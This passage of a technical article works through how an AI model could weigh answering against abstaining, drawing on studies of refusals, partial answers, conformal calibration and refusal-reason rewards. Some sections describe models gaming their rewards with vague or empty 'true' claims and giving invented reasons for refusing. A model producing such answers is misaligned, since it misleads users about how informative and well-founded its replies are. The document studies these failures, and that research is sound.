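The two-thirds figure covers medical errors of every kind, but the calculation counts them all as diagnostic errors, which makes the price too high. The mean payout is the right figure only if it includes suits that ended with no payment. If it left those out and they made up half of all suits, the price would fall to $167. The estimate also leaves out lawyers' fees and damage to a hospital's reputation, which would raise the price.

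A more basic limitation is that $333 measures the deployer's liability, not the patient's harm. On these figures, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors never lead to a suit, so they add nothing to the price, however badly they harm the patient. This is consistent with defining the user as the deploying organisation, but a hospital that sets its threshold from this figure is protecting its budget first, since a patient would presumably pay far more than $333 to avoid a missed cancer.

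### Deriving the price of abstention from the fallback

In their experiments, Zellinger and Thomson vary the prices of error and latency but not the price of abstention. A developer can derive that price from the fallback. Suppose the fallback costs h, in fees and time, and gives the right answer with probability q. If it gives a wrong answer, the user suffers an error after all. So

price of abstention = h + (1 − q) × price of error.

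Substituting this into the rule above gives a simple threshold. The model should answer when

p > q − h / price of error.

The model can be the better choice even when it is somewhat less reliable than the fallback, because using the fallback takes time, money or effort.

In a hypothetical clinic, the fallback is to ask a doctor, who is right 95% of the time. The consultation costs $10 in fees plus a 10-minute wait at $1 a minute, so h = $20. With a price of error of $333, an abstention costs $20 + 0.05 × $333, or about $37. The threshold is 0.95 − 20/333, or about 0.89, and L is about 8. With a price of error of $100 or $1,000, the ends of Zellinger and Thomson's range, the threshold would be 0.75 or 0.93, respectively.

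The same threshold appears earlier in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). A person sees an AI system's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or does the task herself. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −β. Doing the task herself subtracts λ, and she gets it right with probability a. She should accept when the confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). Here 1 + β corresponds to the price of error, since it is the difference in score between a right and a wrong decision. An abstaining model, by contrast, makes this choice for the user.

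As the price of error rises, the threshold approaches q, because a mistake by the fallback also becomes more serious. If the price of abstention were fixed, the threshold would approach 1 instead. In the clinic, the threshold never exceeds 0.95, so a model with a 96% chance of being right should answer however serious an error would be, since the doctor would be wrong more often.

When an error costs only $1, sending a shopper to a $20 consultation is never worthwhile. A shopper's actual fallback is to scroll through the catalogue. If that costs $0.20 in time and succeeds in 90% of cases, the threshold is 0.70.

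In the next table, the price of an error stays at $333, while what the user can do after an abstention varies. The other figures are illustrative.

| What the user does | h | q | Price of abstention | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a doctor | $20 | 0.95 | $37 | 0.89 |
| Searches the web and believes the result | $5 | 0.60 | $138 | 0.58 |
| Has no help and must pick one of two treatments | $0 | 0.50 | $167 | 0.50 |
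| Has no help and goes without, at a loss of $100 | – | – | $100 | 0.70 |
| Has no help and goes without, at a loss of $333 | – | – | $333 | 0 |

The threshold tends to be lower when the user's fallback is worse, so no single threshold suits all of these users. Withholding an answer that is 70% likely to be right does not help someone whose own search is right 60% of the time, even though it may seem wrong to give the least certain answers to the people with the least support.

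A user with no fallback may have to act anyway, in which case q is the chance that her own guess is right. If she can leave the matter alone, her loss from an abstention is the value of the unmet need, and the original rule applies directly. That loss is as large as the loss from an error only if leaving the need unmet does as much damage as being misled.

Many fallbacks can fail in either way. Suppose the web search is right 60% of the time, misleads the user 15% of the time and finds nothing the other 25%, and that finding nothing costs her $50. The price of abstention is then $5 + 0.15 × $333 + 0.25 × $50, or about $67, and the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.80. The search is right as often as before, but she can now see most of its failures.

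### Estimating h and q

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate h when the fallback is a human expert. They work out what qualifications a question requires, how long it takes to answer and what someone with those qualifications earns per hour. They prefer figures from whoever created the questions, such as the pay and time of the people who wrote the reference answers. Otherwise they use related studies, contest rules that imply a time per problem, or market rates for tutors.

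For q, they assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right. The exact value matters because, in the clinic, raising q from 0.95 to 1 moves the threshold from 0.89 to 0.94 and nearly doubles L, from about 8 to about 16.

A developer also has to measure q on the questions where the model abstains, which are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. This contradicts the assumption by Bansal and colleagues that the person is equally accurate on every case.

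Averages over all cases can therefore mislead. Individual volunteers who had labelled Serengeti images for an earlier project were right 96.1% of the time. On images that the model had deferred to humans, participants with no information about the model were right only 58.4% of the time. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and Bondi and colleagues had chosen the second set of images so that the model was right on exactly half. Still, a designer who used 0.96 as q for the deferred images would have set the threshold far too high.

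### How people react to a refusal

The formula assumes that after an abstention the user simply moves on to the fallback. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about refusals mixed in with ordinary answers. They recruited 599 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 18 general-knowledge questions with replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were true, some deliberately false and some refusals.

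One of the five groups saw no refusals, two saw 2 refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw 4. In each pair, one group saw only a sentence such as "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also saw a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

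In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were twice as common, the rise was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even with rare, explained refusals, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals.

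A developer shouldn't use these ratings as prices, because participants had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers, so a false answer did them no harm. On a rough calculation, a refusal scored about 2.3 points below a true answer, while a false answer scored only about 0.75 below. If those gaps were prices, the penalty for abstaining would be about three times the penalty for an error, and the model should never abstain. The ratings are better evidence of how annoying a refusal is, which is one part of h.

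Nahar and colleagues also did not record what participants did after a refusal, and they leave later behaviour and task completion to future work. The replies were fixed in advance, so participants could not rephrase a question and try again.

### What people do after an abstention

Two experiments with classifiers do show what people decide after an abstention, and in both the abstention itself changed their accuracy.

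Bondi and colleagues showed 198 participants 80 images that the model had deferred, and varied the accompanying message. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% of the time with no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the deferral as a sign of a hard image and concentrated more. Showing the model's uncertain prediction lowered accuracy, because participants tended to follow it when it was wrong.

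If the price of an error is $333, each percentage point of q is worth $3.33 per abstention. A 3.5-point gain from a short message would be worth about $12, more than half the cost of the $20 consultation. Nobody has shown that the same gain would occur in a clinic, and a clinical experiment suggests the opposite.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 259 clinicians were asked to treat hospital patients described in written cases. Each patient was short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The clinicians worked on three cases without AI and then six with it. For one group, the system withheld its potentially harmful predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong.

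The table compares clinicians' decisions on the conditions for which the prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. If the accuracy drop were real, it would add about $23 to the price of each abstention, at $333 per error.

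The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. An abstention could then do more harm even if q stayed the same, because the mistakes that follow it are worse.

The different results may come from how much the system withheld. In the Serengeti experiment, each decision concerned one image and one prediction. The clinicians could see predictions for some conditions but not others, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have that condition. This could have happened even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison.

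The wording of a refusal can matter even when the user is a software agent. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), two agents abstained 79.5% of the time when their search tool refused a request without explanation and 83.7% of the time when it explained the refusal. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never abstained and instead searched more before answering.

### Costs outside the formula

The price of abstention covers a single question, but a user who tires of abstentions may stop using the service. Suppose that each abstention drives away 1 shopper in 500, and that a shopper is worth $200 to the shop. Each abstention then loses the shop another $0.40 on average, which raises the price of abstention from $0.30 to $0.70 and lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.30. The same $0.40 would hardly affect the clinic's threshold. Errors can drive users away too, so a full estimate would add a similar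 term to the price of error.

Some evidence suggests that occasional abstentions do little damage to trust. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) found in *Know What Not To Know* that participants considered a classifier that abstained on uncertain cases to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a suggestion. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in how their five groups rated the system as a whole. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty, however, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a 5-point scale. Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. These participants were paid to finish a session that typically took less than 17 minutes, so the study can't show how many customers would leave over several months.

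The formula also omits the time people spend checking answers. Suppose a user at the clinic spends $5 worth of time checking each answer but never catches an error. This makes answering more expensive, so the threshold rises slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90. If the same check instead catches half the errors and sends the user to the doctor in time, errors do less damage on average, and the threshold falls to 0.83.

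How much people check an answer depends partly on how the system presents its uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

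Participants who saw a score for each step checked less themselves, and those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably made participants' answers more accurate. All of the AI's replies gave an answer, so the experiment is evidence only about the cost of answering, not of abstaining. If a clinic added step-by-step scores to its model's answers, its users might check less and catch fewer errors, in which case the threshold of 0.83 would be too low.

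## Giving partial answers and informative refusals their own value

The values so far cover only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They leave out partial answers, such as a year when the question asks for a full date, and refusals that identify the missing fact that makes a problem unsolvable. A developer can give each of these two kinds of reply its own value.

Let p be the probability that a reply is true, v the points it earns if true, and L the error penalty if false. The reply's expected value is p × v − (1 − p) × L, and the model should give whichever reply has the highest expected value. The table applies this to a question about someone's date of birth, with L = 3.

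| Reply | Value if true | Chance of being true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.40 |
| Year alone | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.42 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | – | 0 |

Under a scheme that offers only "answer" or "abstain", the model chooses "I don't know" over the full date and loses the 0.42 points that giving only the year would have earned.

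The year can be the better reply even when the model is confident enough to give the date. If the date had an 80% chance of being right, it would clear the usual threshold of 75%, but its expected value would be only 0.2. The date becomes the better reply when its chance of being right exceeds about 86%.

Partial answers also require more confidence than full ones to be better than abstaining. The condition is p > L/(v + L), which gives 75% for the date and 83% for the year. A reply worth 0.1 would require 97%, because the penalty for being wrong is the same and the gain is much smaller.

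### Where the values come from

A developer can set v by how far a reply narrows the possibilities. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, do this for dates and places. Granularity is the level of detail of an answer, so a day is finer than a year and a year is finer than a century. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years. If a reply leaves a span of w years, its value is

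v = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 / (1/365)).

An answer that gives the day is worth 1, the month 0.73, the year 0.54, the decade 0.36 and the century 0.18. The value of an answer that gives a place depends on how many of 1,092 cities remain possible, which makes a country worth about half as much as a city.

This formula assumes that the user initially knows only the millennium. For a user who already knows the decade, the year is worth 0.28 by the same calculation, and the century is worth nothing. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their scale doesn't reflect how the value of information varies with context.

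Another approach is to value a reply by its effect on the user's decision or fallback. Suppose a genealogist needs a birth certificate and knows only that the birth fell within a certain 20 years. With the exact date, the archive issues the certificate without a search. Otherwise it charges $5 for each year of registers it searches, or $100 for all 20. The right year saves her $95 and is worth 0.95, while the formula, starting from 20 years, gives 0.34. The right decade saves her $50 and is worth 0.5, compared with 0.08 by the formula. Her penalty for a wrong year is close to zero, because she would find no certificate, order a search of the other 19 years and pay $100 in total, the same as without the reply.

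An answer of "1879" is useless to some other users, such as a museum that needs the day and month so it can open an exhibition on a painter's birthday. The next table compares the museum with the original user and with an editor compiling a timeline with one entry per year.

| User | Full date | Year alone | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | −1.40 | 0.42 | Year |
| Museum | −1.40 | 0 | "I don't know", or anything else worth 0 |
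| Timeline editor | 0.80 | 0.80 | Either |

The editor's row uses different values and a different definition of an error. A date with the right year but the wrong day does her no harm, so for her the full date has a 95% chance of being right. The museum would welcome "14 March, but I don't know the year", but that reply doesn't fit on a scale that runs from century to day.

When replies are free text with no natural scale, a developer can have a person or a language model rate them, but the ratings depend on the instructions. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that researchers have often told human and model judges to favour more specific answers. Such ratings would push a model towards giving the date in the example, at an expected loss of 1.4 points. Raters also disagree about how specific answers are. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators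 to compare the specificity of 200 pairs of answers, and the annotators agreed on only 68% of the pairs before discussion.

### Safe and useless answers

The main objection to partial credit is that it rewards vagueness. Any reply that is certain to be true and has a value above zero scores higher than abstaining. A model asked for the birth date of a Victorian novelist could reply "in the nineteenth century" and score 0.18 on Ellinger and Groh's scale, though anyone who asked the question probably knew that already. A model trained on this reward could learn to give such vague answers whenever it was uncertain.

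In principle, the remedy is to measure v relative to what the user already knows. Someone who asks who wrote a novel knows that an author wrote it, so "an author" should have a value of zero. That reply then has no advantage over "I don't know", and is worse if there is any doubt about it or if it takes time to read. In practice, a developer has to guess what users know, and the methods that follow handle this in different ways, with mixed success.

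### Fine-tuning on the finest answer the samples support

Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. They took 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of important biographies and looked up when and where each was born and died. They asked a model each question 20 times, sampling at random so that the replies could differ, and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 replies shared. If the replies named different days in April 1991, that value was "April 1991". They then fine-tuned the model to give the shared value, in wording adapted from its own replies. When at least 16 replies were usable but no value was shared by 16 of them, the model learned to reply "I don't know".

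A few dozen more training examples came from GranolaEQ, a set of questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, such as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". For each of these, the researchers used the most specific answer that the model rated as more probable than each of 20 wrong alternatives, provided that every less specific answer also passed this test.

The researchers tested four models on questions about people held out of training, with an error penalty of L = 1, and compared fine-tuning with several ways of using the untuned model. DRAG, an earlier method, samples 20 replies to each new question and has the model merge them into the most specific answer consistent with all of them. The "best fixed cap" limits every answer to one level of detail, such as the year. The researchers chose this level after testing, using whichever gave each model its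 highest test score.

The table shows the average score per question for dates. The last column is recalculated with L = 3 from the scores Ellinger and Groh report with and without a penalty.

| Model | Untuned | DRAG | Best fixed cap | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.25 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
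| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.56 |

Much of the potential gain was already present in the wrong answers. Nearly three fifths of Ministral's wrong answers contained the right year, so cutting its dates down to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. Fine-tuning did better still for Ministral, because it let the model keep the full date where its samples agreed on one. Qwen also did better with fine-tuning than with dates cut to the year, but the difference could be due to chance, and Gemma did better with dates cut to the year.

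On places, fine-tuning scored higher than the cap for the three smaller models, but DRAG scored higher than fine-tuning for two of them. Gemma scored 0.33 when a prompt asked for the most specific answer it was confident of, compared with 0.17 after fine-tuning, so a developer with a model of that size should try the prompt first.

The recalculated column is less encouraging because, at L = 3, three of the four fine-tuned models would have scored higher on dates by abstaining on every question. One reason is that the training targets required the same 80% agreement at every level of detail. By the rule above, a correct century earns 0.18 points, so it is worth giving only if it has an 85% chance of being right when L = 1, and a 94% chance when L = 3. A developer with a higher penalty would need to retrain with a higher agreement threshold, especially for coarse answers.

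Agreement among samples is also only an estimate of p. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 replies from the untuned Gemma gave 1898. The fine-tuned model left out the day and month but still gave the same wrong year.

The scale limits the reward for vagueness on dates. The smallest model, LFM, scored best when the precision of its answers was capped at the century. With that cap it was right 87% of the time, the highest accuracy in the study, but it scored only 0.03 points per question.

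The protection is weaker for questions without a fixed scale. Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of questions they had left out of training, such as those about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. For these, they compared answers in pairs, ranking a right answer above an abstention, an abstention above a wrong answer, and the more specific of two right answers above the other. As a check, they added a stock reply to the comparison for each kind of question, such as "was written by an author", and counted it as right every time.

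The fine-tuned models beat the stock reply on 32% to 34% of questions, up from 7% to 25% before tuning, and lost to it on 48% to 64%. But on 19% of questions the fine-tuned Qwen gave a correct answer that was no more informative than the stock reply, which the untuned Qwen never did. The ranking can't penalise such answers because it places any true statement above "I don't know".

Gemma shows a different drawback. Before fine-tuning, it abstained on about half of these questions. Afterwards it almost never did, and its share of right answers rose from 25% to 36%, while its share of wrong ones rose from 24% to 61%. Partial answers had replaced abstentions, most of which were worth keeping. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 80% agreement level may have contributed to this by encouraging Gemma to answer when its samples disagreed.

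### Bounding the error rate of vaguer claims

A developer who distrusts agreement among samples can check it against known answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to bound how often a system will be wrong.

They treat a claim as the set of possibilities it leaves open. "Born on 8 May 1994" leaves one date open, "born in 1994" leaves 365, and "I don't know" leaves them all. Abstaining is then the vaguest claim a model can make. Their method builds a ladder of claims for each question:

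1. Sample 100 answers from the model and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and keep adding the groups most similar to those already included, so that each set contains the one before. For the date of Brexit, if "2020" is the most common answer, "2019" joins before "2016", even if "2016" is more frequent.
3. Have a second language model write a claim for each set that fits every answer in it and excludes the answers left out.

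What remains is to choose λ, the number of the 100 samples that the claim must cover. A higher λ gives vaguer claims. The user names a tolerable error rate ε and a small probability α that the procedure will fail. For each λ, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above ε, using calibration questions with known answers. It accepts λ only if the claims at that setting were wrong so rarely that the test rejects the hypothesis. If R(λ) is the error rate on new questions, the guarantee is

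P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen setting produces false claims on no more than 20% of new questions. This probability is over the random draw of calibration questions.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are independent draws from the same population, so it does not hold if a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about drug doses. Like the ceilings on error rates in classical rejection, it also applies only to the average. The error rate could be far above 20% on questions about obscure people if it is below 20% on questions about famous ones.

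Calibration accounts for wrong consensus of the kind Gemma showed for Urey. If a model's samples often agree on falsehoods, its claims fail on the calibration questions and the procedure sets a higher λ. But the procedure can't identify which consensus is wrong, so it makes all claims vaguer.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, using half the questions for calibration and half for testing. The share of true claims in the test half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the method was not much more cautious than the guarantee required. The same held on 4,289 questions that people typed into Google. When the researchers only prompted Llama to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence they asked for.

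They also fine-tuned Llama on the resulting claims so that it could rewrite a statement to match a requested level of confidence. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged even when asked for a statement it was confident in. It was less certain that "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", and gave only the year when asked for a statement it was only somewhat confident in.

The guarantee does not require claims to be useful. Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure truth without penalising generality, so they told their judge to accept "Something" when the right answer was "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A system that gave only such replies would satisfy any error limit. The paper's claim that its approach makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA should be read with these instructions in mind.

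The method's main defence against empty claims is the third step, because a claim that must exclude the rejected answers can't be completely empty. The fine-tuned rewriter has no such check, and when asked for statements it was confident in, it sometimes produced empty ones. The number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played became "a positive integer". Miguel Díaz's birthday became a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". A claim about Tim Whitnall's date of birth became a statement that no information about it is available, which looks like an abstention but may be false.

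In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) notes the same weakness in a related conformal method that removes doubtful claims from a draft. A valid average error rate does not ensure that the remaining text is informative.

A developer can attach values to the claims and choose the λ with the highest average score. In an invented example, 20% of claims are false at one setting, and the true ones are worth 0.7 on average. At a stricter setting only 5% are false, but the true ones are worth 0.2 on average. At L = 1 the looser setting scores higher, 0.36 to 0.14. At L = 3 the stricter setting does, 0.04 to −0.04. The right error limit depends on both L and v, so a user who picks ε directly is guessing what this calculation would give.

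### Rewarding a refusal for its reason

Vaguer answers don't help when a question has no answer. A problem might define x and ask for x² + y without defining y. "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, but "I don't know, because the problem doesn't define y" also shows the user how to fix the problem. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to give the second kind of reply, using the following rewards.

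| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right reason | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong reason or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The model also earns a point for following the required format.

Giving credit for the right reason makes refusing worthwhile even when the model is less sure that a question is unanswerable. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, k the chance that the model would state the right reason, and p its chance of answering correctly if an answer exists. Refusing scores u × (0.3 + 0.7k) − (1 − u) on average, and answering scores (1 − u) × p. With p = 0.5, a model that never finds the right reason should refuse only when u is above 83%. If it finds the right reason 80% of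 the time, the threshold falls to 64%.

These rewards suit questions with missing information but not gaps in the model's own knowledge. When the model doesn't know the answer to a clearly answerable question, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so training favours the guess. A developer who wants both kinds of abstention would have to change the reward for answerable questions.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, some with answers and others with refusals and the reasons for them. They then applied reinforcement learning to pairs of questions, one answerable and one not, with unanswerable questions making up about 30% of the mix. A small language model, the verifier, compared each stated reason with a reference and determined whether the response received the extra 0.7.

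They tested the result on about 2,900 questions from fields including mathematics, medicine and fact-checking, and used o4-mini to judge the reasons. The table gives percentages for the unanswerable questions.

| System | Refused | Refused with the right reason | Share of refusals with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 9.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 13 |
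| Fine-tuning on examples only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 71 |
| Both stages, no reward for the reason | 64.5 | 50.2 | 78 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 | 50.1 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 66.2 | 60.1 | 91 |

Abstain-R1 improves greatly on the model it started from, but little of the improvement comes from the reward for giving the right reason. With that reward, 81% of refusals gave the right reason, compared with 78% without it. The model learned to explain its refusals mostly from the written examples. With reinforcement learning alone, it learned to refuse but not to explain why. Prompting a model ten times the size with five examples produced more correct reasons than training did, though a developer would then pay to run the larger model on every question.

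The training did little harm to performance on answerable questions. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but wrongful refusals also rose, from 18.8% to 20.4%.

A vague reason should earn little here, because the verifier compares it with a reference that states what is missing. The verifier was too strict. Of 174 reasons, mostly about mathematics, it accepted 61, and o4-mini marked only 2 of those incorrect. But the verifier also rejected 94 that o4-mini marked correct. This strictness makes it hard to earn the reward with an empty or false reason, but it also denies the reward to many good ones, which may be why the reward added so little.

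The remaining danger is that a refusal may give a false reason. According to o4-mini's judgments, about 19% of Abstain-R1's refusals did this. If the model says the range for x is missing when the missing information is actually y, the user may find the range, return, and still have no answer. The reward for this reply is 0.3, the same as for a bare refusal, so the model isn't penalized for inventing a reason.

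Penalizing false reasons would change that. If a right reason adds 0.7 points and a false one subtracts e, giving a reason raises the expected score when k is above e/(0.7 + e). With e = 1, the model should give a reason only if it has at least a 59% chance of being right, and otherwise say just "I don't know". At Abstain-R1's measured rate of 81%, always giving a reason raises the average score as long as the penalty for a false one is less than about 3 points, which is the penalty for a wrong answer in the birth-date example.

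## Choosing a price when users' stakes differ or are unknown

The genealogist, the museum and the timeline editor needed different values of the error penalty L for the same reply. A general-purpose chatbot usually can't distinguish between them, but it still has to answer or abstain, so in effect it applies one L to all of them.

Suppose many people ask a chatbot how long someone has to sue after a car accident in a certain state, and its best answer has a 70% chance of being right. Of these users, 90% are law students revising for a test, and for them L = 1. The other 10% are injured people who could miss the deadline if the answer is wrong, and for them L = 9. On average, an answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points to a student and 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 points to an injured person.

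| Policy | Each student | Each claimant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0.16 |
| Abstain for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the students | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, the right penalty is the average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which puts the threshold at 64%. At 70% the chatbot should therefore answer. The average score of 0.16 combines a small gain for each student with a loss five times as large for each claimant. The 64% threshold is too high for the students, whose own threshold is 50%, and too low for the claimants, whose threshold is 90%. Between 50% and 64% the chatbot withholds answers that would help the students, and between 64% and 90% it gives claimants answers they would be better off without.

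Averaging the two thresholds instead of the two penalties gives 54%, which is too low. At p = 0.6 the chatbot would then answer everyone and lose 0.12 points per question on average.

A single price also depends on how much each person's points count. L is the harm of an error relative to the value of a right answer for one person, so it doesn't measure how much more a right answer matters to a claimant than to a student. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a student and $10 to a claimant, and an error costs the student $1 and the claimant $90. The two values of L haven't changed, but answering everyone now loses $1.64 per question, and the best common threshold rises to 84%.

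Knowing who is asking would raise the average from 0.16 to 0.36 points per question, so no method of finding out can be worth more than 0.20 points per question here.

### A default from the developer

The simplest option is for the developer to choose one policy for everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for defaults because they let people predict what a model will do without writing their own instructions, and people can still ask for something else. The article also points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the conversation. A default doesn't require guesses about the user.

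OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes a default for uncertain answers. The left column of the table gives its ranking of outcomes as of October 2025, from best to worst. The two sets of scores are invented.

| Outcome | Lenient scores | Strict scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
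| Hedged wrong answer | −0.1 | −8 |
| Confident wrong answer | −0.2 | −9 |

Both sets of scores fit the ranking. With the lenient scores, L is 0.2, and a confident answer beats abstaining when its chance of being right is above 17%. With the strict scores, L is 9 and the threshold is 90%. The ranking places a wrong answer below no answer, which rules out L = 0, the scoring used in an ordinary exam. But every L above zero fits, so the ranking doesn't determine a threshold.

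It doesn't settle when to hedge, either. Hedging an answer raises its expected score when p is below 50% under the lenient scores and below 91% under the strict ones.

The worked examples in the Spec narrow the range of prices a little, but not to a single price. For a hard competition problem in mathematics, OpenAI gives the same grade, "minor issues", to a flawed solution with a caveat and to an admission of failure after some attempts. For the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin" (a code that a standard program computes from a text), it grades a hedged wrong code as a violation and approves of "I'm not sure" with advice to use a dedicated tool. A hedged error is therefore roughly as bad as abstaining on the mathematics problem, but clearly worse on the hash. This may be because a user who gets no answer can compute the hash at once with the right tool, but has no such tool for the competition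 problem.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the ranking.

OpenAI could make the default more predictable by publishing the confidence threshold above which the chatbot answers. If claimants knew the threshold was 64%, they would know that an answer alone might not be reliable enough for them. But they still couldn't tell a 70% answer from a 95% one, so they would have to call a lawyer either way. Publishing the threshold also helps only if models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

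### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Users who know their stakes can state them. If its users have similar needs, an operator (the company that runs a product built on the model) can estimate their price and state it for all of them. OpenAI ranks an operator's instructions above a user's, so a law firm's request for caution would override a client's request for a quick guess. This suits the firm if it bears the liability.

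The strongest argument for this option is that only users know how much an error would harm them, and they have no reason to misstate it. If a claimant understates her L, she gets answers she would be better off without, and if a student overstates his, he loses answers he could have used. This holds as long as the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A claimant who suspects the model is overconfident has good reason to exaggerate her L.

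Most users won't state a penalty unprompted, but the chatbot can ask whether the question is for study or for a real claim. If the time and annoyance of replying take 0.05 points from each person, the average falls from 0.36 to 0.31, still well above 0.16. Asking helps only when p is between 50% and 90%, because the chatbot should abstain for both groups below that range and answer both above it.

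A model must also act on the stakes it is given. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating payoffs in the prompt: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Evaluators call a question that states its scoring an open rubric. Answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, so the threshold is 70%, equivalent to L of about 2.3. The researchers did not train the models on these payoffs. The prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers asked it to answer anyway.

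The I-CALM experiments used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and things. The next table compares the full I-CALM prompt with asking the question alone. The payoffs per question are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers wrong | Payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
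| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
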